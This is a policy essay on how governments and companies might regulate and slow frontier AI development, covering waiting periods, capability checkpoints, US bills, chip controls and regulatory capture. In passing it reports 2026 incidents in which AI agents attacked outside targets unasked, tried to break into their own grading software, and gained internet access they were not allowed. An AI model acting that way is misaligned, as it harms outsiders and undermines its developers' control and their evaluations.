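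Even so, Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real. They also fault the old arrangement for giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have required costly safeguards or a pause. A law that relied on companies to measure their own models against a threshold would give them the same incentive.

Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do, and will adopt the more demanding ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A player who expects a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way. Williams and Freund conclude that a company with this view of the problem should push harder for regulation, and Amodei's November legislative proposals are at least a step toward that.

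### The incidents of 2026

In the July incident, by Amodei's account, many agents worked together, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. In September another OpenAI research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have, though OpenAI said it had contained the incident.

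These events are strong evidence that developers do not fully control their most capable systems and that their mistakes can harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because none of the accounts shows that competitive haste caused the failures. A developer with no rivals might have made the same errors.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, says the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence did too.

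They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, because they said every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories know the industry from the inside, and many would lose money if it slowed. But they are a small, self-selected minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives the letter's full text and a rough count of signatures. Soon after the letter's publication, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8% of its workforce, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The workforce figures come from LinkedIn and are approximate.

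OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, criticised it for understating the danger.

One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, raised a problem that the two-company game leaves out. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Amodei likewise writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. So companies might need the government's permission to slow down together, even if they were all willing to do so without being forced.

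### When companies did slow down

In the simple game, neither company ever slows down, but two real companies did in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after the September incident, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

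Anthropic's delay, which came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Freedom Bunker reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the training delay, and that he would extend it if the company's progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait before newly trained models that advance the frontier could be used for research on future models, except for safety work.

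Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, then, but it is unclear whether they do it enough. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and in each case the company that paused also decided when the pause would end. Anthropic spent part of its delay protecting its new model against theft, which serves the company as well as the public. Not all of its rivals held back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google was not necessarily careless, but its releases show how far a company can fall behind while it waits.

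Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to expect the company to recognise that moment and act on it.

### Who should set the pace

Even if every executive were as careful as anyone could wish, some critics would still object that a few private citizens were deciding how much risk everyone else faces.

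Karpf, writing days after Amodei's September essay, accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and argues that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Representative Casar made the same point after the November essay, writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" in a post that Common Dreams reproduces.

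AI executives largely accept that companies should not make these decisions alone. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, says his company has accepted that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress. He adds that voters and lawmakers cannot decide without information that the companies now hold.

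People don't normally vote on how fast companies improve products such as smartphones. The democratic argument therefore depends on the earlier point about outsiders, who can't avoid a product's risks by refusing to buy it. The case for a public decision is much weaker where a model endangers only the people who choose to use it.

The argument for government action doesn't settle what the government would decide. Voters may prefer faster development, and their representatives may choose badly or serve themselves. An American decision would also bind companies whose models affect people who can't vote in American elections.

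### Is AI a normal technology?

The case for special rules assumes that advanced AI is unusually dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and institutions adapt slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI with familiar tools such as monitoring and auditing. They would rather make society resilient to failures than restrict who may build powerful models, partly because such restrictions concentrate power.

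Their view fits much of what happened in July. Intruders entered computer systems, as intruders often do, and the damage was small.

But slow adoption in the wider economy does little to protect against accidents inside a laboratory, and the July agents were still being tested. A developer can also use its own models long before anyone else does. By June, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Governments also heavily regulate normal technologies that can kill bystanders, which is why aircraft need certificates. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the case for capability ceilings is much weaker, but the case for incident reports and security standards mostly holds.

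The economist Robin Hanson went further in his reply to Bailey in *Debate*, a 2023 exchange in Reason magazine. He argued that AI is much like other software, which developers test cheaply and thoroughly. He wrote that failures mainly hurt the firm and its customers, who already have reasons to prevent them. He also thought it was too early to write rules, because hardly anyone knew how future systems would fail.

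The agents in the 2026 events targeted outsiders, which counts against the claim about customers. The events also weaken the claim that it is too early to act. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world, but that researchers now have real failures to study. Hanson's point still applies to failures that nobody has seen, and rules written for July's incident may be useless against a different kind of failure.

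Other doubts concern catastrophe itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction scenarios as conditional arguments, not forecasts. For extinction to occur, a first failure must have serious effects and spread widely, efforts to stop it must fail, and then survival or recovery must fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. The July incident is evidence of a first failure with real effects on outsiders, but people stopped it long before it became a catastrophe.

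Supporters of regulation reply that their case doesn't depend on AI causing extinction. Damage on the scale Amodei fears would already be more than many companies could pay for. The likelihood of catastrophe should affect how strict the measures are, and someone who finds it far-fetched can still support audits while rejecting a ban.

### Would liability and reputation be enough?

A sceptic may accept that developers can harm outsiders and still see no need for new rules. Courts already award damages, and a developer known for recklessness may lose customers and staff. Relying on liability also avoids giving officials the power to decide which models may exist, which is important for the reasons given in the previous sections.

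Reputation does have some effect. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work on a model, and Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause. Companies can also earn a good reputation only for behaviour that outsiders can see.

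Liability works best for harms that a court can trace to a developer and that the developer can afford. It gives much less protection against damage that exceeds what the company can pay, or damage so widespread that no one remains to collect compensation. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken existing liability, but he says liability is not enough to ensure safety.

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect a company before anything went wrong, and might do it better than a government office. But the largest losses would be too big for insurers too, and not all competitors would buy the insurance unless the law required it.

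## The measures proposed and the power each gives the state

Under compulsory insurance, officials would decide little more than whether a company had a valid policy. Most of the other proposals under consideration would give officials much more power by having them judge a company's models or plans.

The US government already has some of this power. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government, not for technical or business reasons. This happened without a general statute on frontier models, so passing one could limit such decisions as well as authorise them, by specifying which official decides, the evidence required and how long an order lasts.

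The first five measures in the table come from Amodei's essay of 30 November. OpenAI's leaders proposed the sixth on the same day, two are bills in Congress, and some controls on chips already exist. The last column gives one plausible abuse of each power, not a prediction.

| Measure | What officials must know | What they could forbid | Who decides | A possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Plans for models that do not exist yet | Nothing directly | Evaluators or a regulator review the reports | Leaking plans to a rival |
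| Testing | What unreleased models can do | Training, internal use or release | A government agency | Finding a critic's model "unacceptable" |
| Embedded evaluators | A company's daily work | Nothing directly | Government staff or licensed private examiners | Collecting information for other purposes |
| Waiting period | Which models worked on which research | Using a new model to improve its successors | An agency sets the length | Lengthening the wait to hurt one company |
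| Capability checkpoints | Each model's abilities and safeguards | Training or use above a threshold | An agency | Placing the threshold between two rivals |
| OpenAI's limits | Test scores and monitoring results | Not settled | Not settled | Depends on who runs the scheme |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, audits and safety assessments | Development, internal use or release | The Secretary of Commerce | Declaring an emergency for political reasons |
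| Sanders–Casar bill | Development plans | Superintelligence, and advanced development until rules exist | A new federal department | Prolonging the pause by issuing no rules |
| Chip controls | Who owns or rents chips, and where | Sales and rentals | The Commerce Department | Trading licences for favours |

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay outlines a law but is not a draft bill, so many details are open. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is a hostile commentary but summarizes the essay in detail.

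Under the mildest principle, a company would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. The company would disclose serious incidents to the public but could limit sensitive material to evaluators or regulators. This gives the government no formal veto, although an official could create an informal one by repeatedly sending reports back for revision.

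thezvi has the opposite worry, that companies could easily game the reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its own safety policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

Testing would give the government much more power. Agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for national security risks, including those involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also try to break through the security protecting the company's secrets, including the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could, after a defined administrative process, block the model's release and even its training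 or internal use.

In an earlier version of the plan, Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The comparison overstates how reliable AI testing is. Engineers know a good deal about how a wing fails, whereas Anthropic's own tests could not show whether its models had crossed its danger thresholds. An official who must decide on inconclusive results will sometimes be guessing, and a court or legislator will struggle to tell an honest guess from a political one. The administrative process therefore matters a great deal, especially whether the agency must publish its reasons, meet a deadline and defend its decision on appeal.

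Deadlines for government testing can also weaken the requirement to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and developers could release their models if it missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Making developers wait for a late evaluation would protect the public better, but it would also let an agency block a model by doing nothing.

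Embedded evaluators would know more about a company than any other outsider. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's September version, in which they would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Government evaluators would be harder for the company to influence, but they would also give the state a permanent view of the company's unreleased models and security weaknesses. thezvi reports that companies have already held back some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. A later section discusses whether evaluators can be independent of the companies at all.

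The strongest proposal is a system of capability checkpoints. An agency would set capability levels and the safeguards required at each one, and would block the training or use of any model that exceeded a level without them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. The agency could act before a danger was imminent, which gives it time to prevent a crisis but also lets it block a model based on a forecast. The same agency would set the levels and judge which companies had crossed them. Amodei suggests giving the job to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has little independence from the president.

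### What a waiting period would do

Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used to improve future frontier models, probably with an exception for safety research. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Because the proposal includes numbers, readers can estimate its effect.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, which is about 3.0 generations a year (365/120). Adding a 90-day wait that does not overlap with any other work makes each generation take 210 days and reduces the rate to about 1.7 a year. On the same assumption, Anthropic's own 14-day wait reduces it only to about 2.7.

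If a rival works at the same speed but does not wait, the waiting company takes w days longer on each generation and so loses w days of its lead every 120 + w days. A lead of L months therefore lasts L × (120 + w)/w months.

| Wait | Generations a year | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
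| 14 days | 2.7 | 29 months | 57 months | 115 months |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On these figures, a company that waited 90 days by itself would lose a three-month lead in seven months, whereas a 14-day wait would set it back very little. This may explain why Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily and wants a law to impose the 90-day one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

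A law that bound every American company would not change their relative positions, but it would not bind Chinese developers. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, a 90-day wait would erase the American lead in 14 to 28 months. According to InfoCom, he proposes slowing them down too by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and making it harder to train models on the outputs of American models. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, American delays would also slow them, and the lead would last longer than the table shows.

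The table probably exaggerates the delay. During the 90 days, researchers could collect data, plan experiments, and keep using the previous model. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but the wait would withhold only the newest model's share of that help.

The wait matters more if AI speeds up the rest of the work. If a generation took only 30 days, a company could produce about 12 a year without a wait but only 3 with a 90-day one. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would limit a chain of models in which each helps to build the next to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow about 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which fits the 90-day version much better than Anthropic's experiment.

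To enforce the rule, inspectors would need a company's detailed internal records to determine which model had done what. They would then have to decide whether the work counted as improving future models. Amodei describes a spectrum of uses, from writing code that filters data, which AI models already do, to building a successor with no human involvement. A company could also argue that its new model wasn't significantly more capable than the old one. However, a wait of the same length for every company would be harder to use as a punishment than one that officials set case by case.

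### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose that developers limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. They worry that even a system that behaves as intended could escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models crossed each threshold, the first of which would concern whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

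InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the essay does not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. As it stands, the proposal gives the state no new power. If companies enforced the limits themselves, they could hold back a competitor, while enforcement by a government would make the scheme much like Amodei's checkpoints.

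OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

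Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that nobody has to interpret. Lower is better, but the number depends on how a company divides text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1/64, but one divides it into three pieces and the other into six. Their perplexities would be the cube root of 64, which is 4, and the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The second model would look twice as good, although both predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character, but every company would also have to use the same text, and regulators would have to keep that text secret so that nobody trained on it.

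Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. How well a model predicts text also does not show by itself whether the model can break into a computer, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

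### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The condition is narrow, but the power it allows is very broad. The Secretary is a political appointee responsible for American trade, which may lead to too few orders as easily as too many.

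Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The government would learn from the new audits how far each company had automated its research, which no current federal law requires a company to reveal.

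Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when those systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Waiting for an incident makes the power harder to misuse politically, because officials would have to point to something that had happened. It also means that a shutdown would come too late if the harm is irreversible.

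The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a scientific board. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced development until the department existed and had issued safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by delaying the rules, or shorten it by quickly issuing weak ones.

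The bill's reach also depends on its definitions. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Existing models accelerate research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban could therefore cover systems that companies use today if any one of these abilities is enough, but it might miss a very dangerous model if all of them are required. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the department would have to decide which ones it covers.

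### Control through computing power

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips. Few companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture the most advanced ones, and the data centres that hold them need a great deal of electricity and cooling. A government can therefore count chips and data centres in a way that it cannot count programs, which are easy to copy and hide.

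A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would need about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or more than nine months on 10,000. This rough estimate assumes that each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, about the rating of Nvidia's H200, and that the run achieves 40% of that rate.

Sales records are the simplest source of information, although they indicate only what a buyer might be able to do with its chips, not how it uses them. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to US licensing records that a House committee chair released in November. If Tencent's chips matched the assumptions above, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May,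 and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Location checks can reveal chip smuggling. In one method, a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a developer in one country can still rent chips located in another, the loophole that the Commerce Department's November rule addresses. To close it, officials or cloud providers must know who the customers are, and sometimes who controls a customer that is a shell company.

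The inspectors would also learn about people who have done nothing wrong. Rental records would show who was using computing power, how much and when. A sudden increase in use could reveal a drug company's new project or a newspaper's investigation of a large set of leaked files. If inspectors also examined what the chips were computing, they could see customers' data and the questions people asked a chatbot.

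Officials need very little of this information to find a large training run. A customer who rents 100 chips for 30 days uses 3,000 chip-days, about 0.1% of what a run of 10^26 operations needs on the same assumptions. A law could therefore exempt almost every ordinary customer from reporting. But a developer might split a run among many accounts, which would give officials a reason to lower the reporting threshold and link accounts together. The search for a few large training runs could then produce a register of everyone who rents computing power, unless the statute limits what officials may collect and how long they may keep it.

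Chip controls are also open to favouritism. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November it restricted exports to Megaspeed. The episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a licensing office whose decisions are worth billions to the companies it deals with, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly.

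Even perfect chip records would miss much of what the other proposals try to control. A company could break a waiting period using chips it lawfully owned, and the records would look the same as if it had complied.

### Thresholds and discretion

Drafters of these laws have to choose between numerical definitions, which go out of date, and broad terms, which officials then have to interpret. The definitions in many state and federal bills may not fit future models, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

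HotAir reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, as the EU does, while California and New York use 10^26 and today's frontier models are trained with about 10^27. If those figures are right, a law that Amodei describes as aimed at frontier companies would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used for frontier models. The threshold may be deliberately low because better methods can make a smaller model dangerous, but the law would then cover more companies than its supporters say.

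Any fixed compute threshold eventually becomes outdated. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a threshold set at today's maximum would be a tenth of the new maximum after about 20 months. The law would then apply to more and more ordinary developers, while a dangerous model trained with little compute could still fall below the threshold.

Broad terms avoid this but give power to whoever interprets them. Two Secretaries of Commerce could have applied "imminent catastrophic risk" differently to the July attack on Hugging Face. One might require evidence that a disaster was days away, and would have done nothing because the damage was minimal. Another might consider any agent that attacks outside companies an imminent danger. By Amodei's account, similar incidents had happened across the industry, so the second Secretary could have issued an order against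 almost any leading company, including one the Secretary wanted to punish.

Legislators can limit how much officials get to decide. California's SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures define how severe the harm must be, but someone still has to judge how likely it is. Congress could also let an agency update a computation threshold only through a public rule that applies to every company, and make the threshold lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it. An official could still set a bad threshold, but would find it harder to change it quietly for one company.

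### Is Amodei's plan too weak or too strong?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies should stop building systems that might kill everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that Anthropic would no longer be able to control its models after six more generations. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days, while Amodei's proposed 90 days would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do, and argues that someone who might destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally.

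Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also finds the proposed waits too short. He says the plan would let companies come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The ceiling of about four generations a year partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

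Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make his five principles a top priority. Bullock says this would be easy to test by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

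Critics who find the plan too strong point to China. HotAir objects that the law would bind only American laboratories, although Chinese ones released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. It cites one index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that gap meant a real lead of one month, a 90-day wait would more than use it up. But a single index is weak evidence, and a comparison of released models leaves out models that American companies are still testing internally.

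Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expects AI companies to queue for approval of their models, as drivers do at a licensing office. Sacks and HotAir both think the rules would favour Anthropic, a claim the next section examines.

Westover and Sheffield think the plan is too weak, but they share part of this suspicion. They argue that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator that judges models one by one may give companies a "stamp of approval" while they carry on as before. This is an objection to every kind of licensing, and it is why they lean toward a halt. But under a ban on superintelligence, an official would still have to use the same tests to decide whether a particular model had reached the forbidden level.

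## The objections from capture, delay and error

Sacks and HotAir both suspect that Amodei's rules would benefit Anthropic more than the public. Economists call this regulatory capture, an idea much older than the AI industry. It means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public.

### Why firms shape the rules that bind them

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 for each of roughly 205 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the industry valued the quota as highly as $2.5 billion in cash. A politician who opposed it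 could expect to get little gratitude from drivers and to face a well-funded opponent at the next election. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

Stigler also explained why firms often prefer rules to subsidies. New firms will enter an industry to share a subsidy, but a licensing rule can keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truck and bus operators filed about 41,000 new applications for federal licences between 1945 and 1959, while the number of licensed carriers fell from 20,788 to 15,923.

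Sometimes a rival industry captures the regulator. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern about road damage can't explain that difference.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A critic in ProMarket thinks he "overclaims" by calling capture the rule. Stigler's own statistics are mixed. States with better highways allowed heavier trucks, which suggests that the public's interest in its roads influenced the limits, along with the interests of farmers and railways. He admitted that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust". The theory is good evidence that capture is a standing risk, but not that every regulator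 is captured.

The theory of capture applies to industries with a few rich firms and an inattentive public. Frontier AI has a few rich firms, but for now the public is paying attention, since AI and data centres were a major issue in the November election. Even so, few voters will follow an agency's decisions about which tests to accept, and those decisions may be worth billions to a developer.

### The charge against Anthropic

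Sacks has accused Anthropic of capture since October 2025, when he was still advising the White House. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post provoked the accusation, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

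By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The leading laboratories would fund the body, which would decide which models count as "frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Independent experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board. Sacks thinks it would really be a government agency that approves models before release, and calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He expects approvals to take years, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and the result to be "pure regulatory capture", as Freedom Bunker quotes him.

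Slowness and capture are different faults, because a slow agency would hurt Anthropic too, while a captured one would presumably approve Anthropic's models quickly. Sacks could still be right about both slowness and capture if large companies can withstand long waits for approval and small ones can't.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability and on companies' own restraint. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and could simply slow down. He also told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". This advice is easier to follow if the two companies are far ahead, because a company that slows down alone soon loses a short lead.

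Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case two days later, though "cartel" is Sacks's word. He said competition and liability already give each company enough reason to be careful, according to Thomas (2026) in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. Plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four rivals now make much the same argument, according to Constantin (2026) in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*.

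Meta's recent history also shows a limit of liability, which can take effect long after the alleged harm begins. Weeks earlier, the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

The worry about a cartel is serious because the payoffs in the earlier game could also describe two companies that agree to spend less on improving their products, at their customers' expense. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that a slower race might save the developers billions of dollars in training costs. Telling a safety pact from a cartel requires judging whether bystanders gain more from the delay than customers lose, and the companies are the wrong people to make that judgment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission,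 wants everyone to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

Howard made an early version of the case in 2023, in reply to a white paper on frontier regulation. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. He worried about power as well as market share. He argued that because a model is a general-purpose tool, a regulator can prevent misuse only by denying the public access to the model itself and limiting people to a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The companies would still have full access and could use it to build better models, which would widen their lead over the public. People who crave power would then look for jobs in those companies or in the government departments that make the decisions. Howard would regulate how people use models instead of how companies develop them.

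He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That argument looks weaker after July 2026, when agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. His point about unequal access still holds, and it applies most strongly to an order that blocks a model's release but lets its developer keep using it.

### What the rules would cost small companies

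Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that, after Amodei's November essay, Sacks wrote that the proposed rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August. A startup with revenue of $100 million would pay half of its revenue.

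Older industries provide some support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that even rules that improve safety can favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the costs of approval far better than small innovators, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. There is little to measure yet for frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Sacks gives no figure for the costs.

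Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Under such an exemption, the startup in the example and most makers of small custom models pay nothing. Politicians often favour small firms anyway. Stigler found that under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

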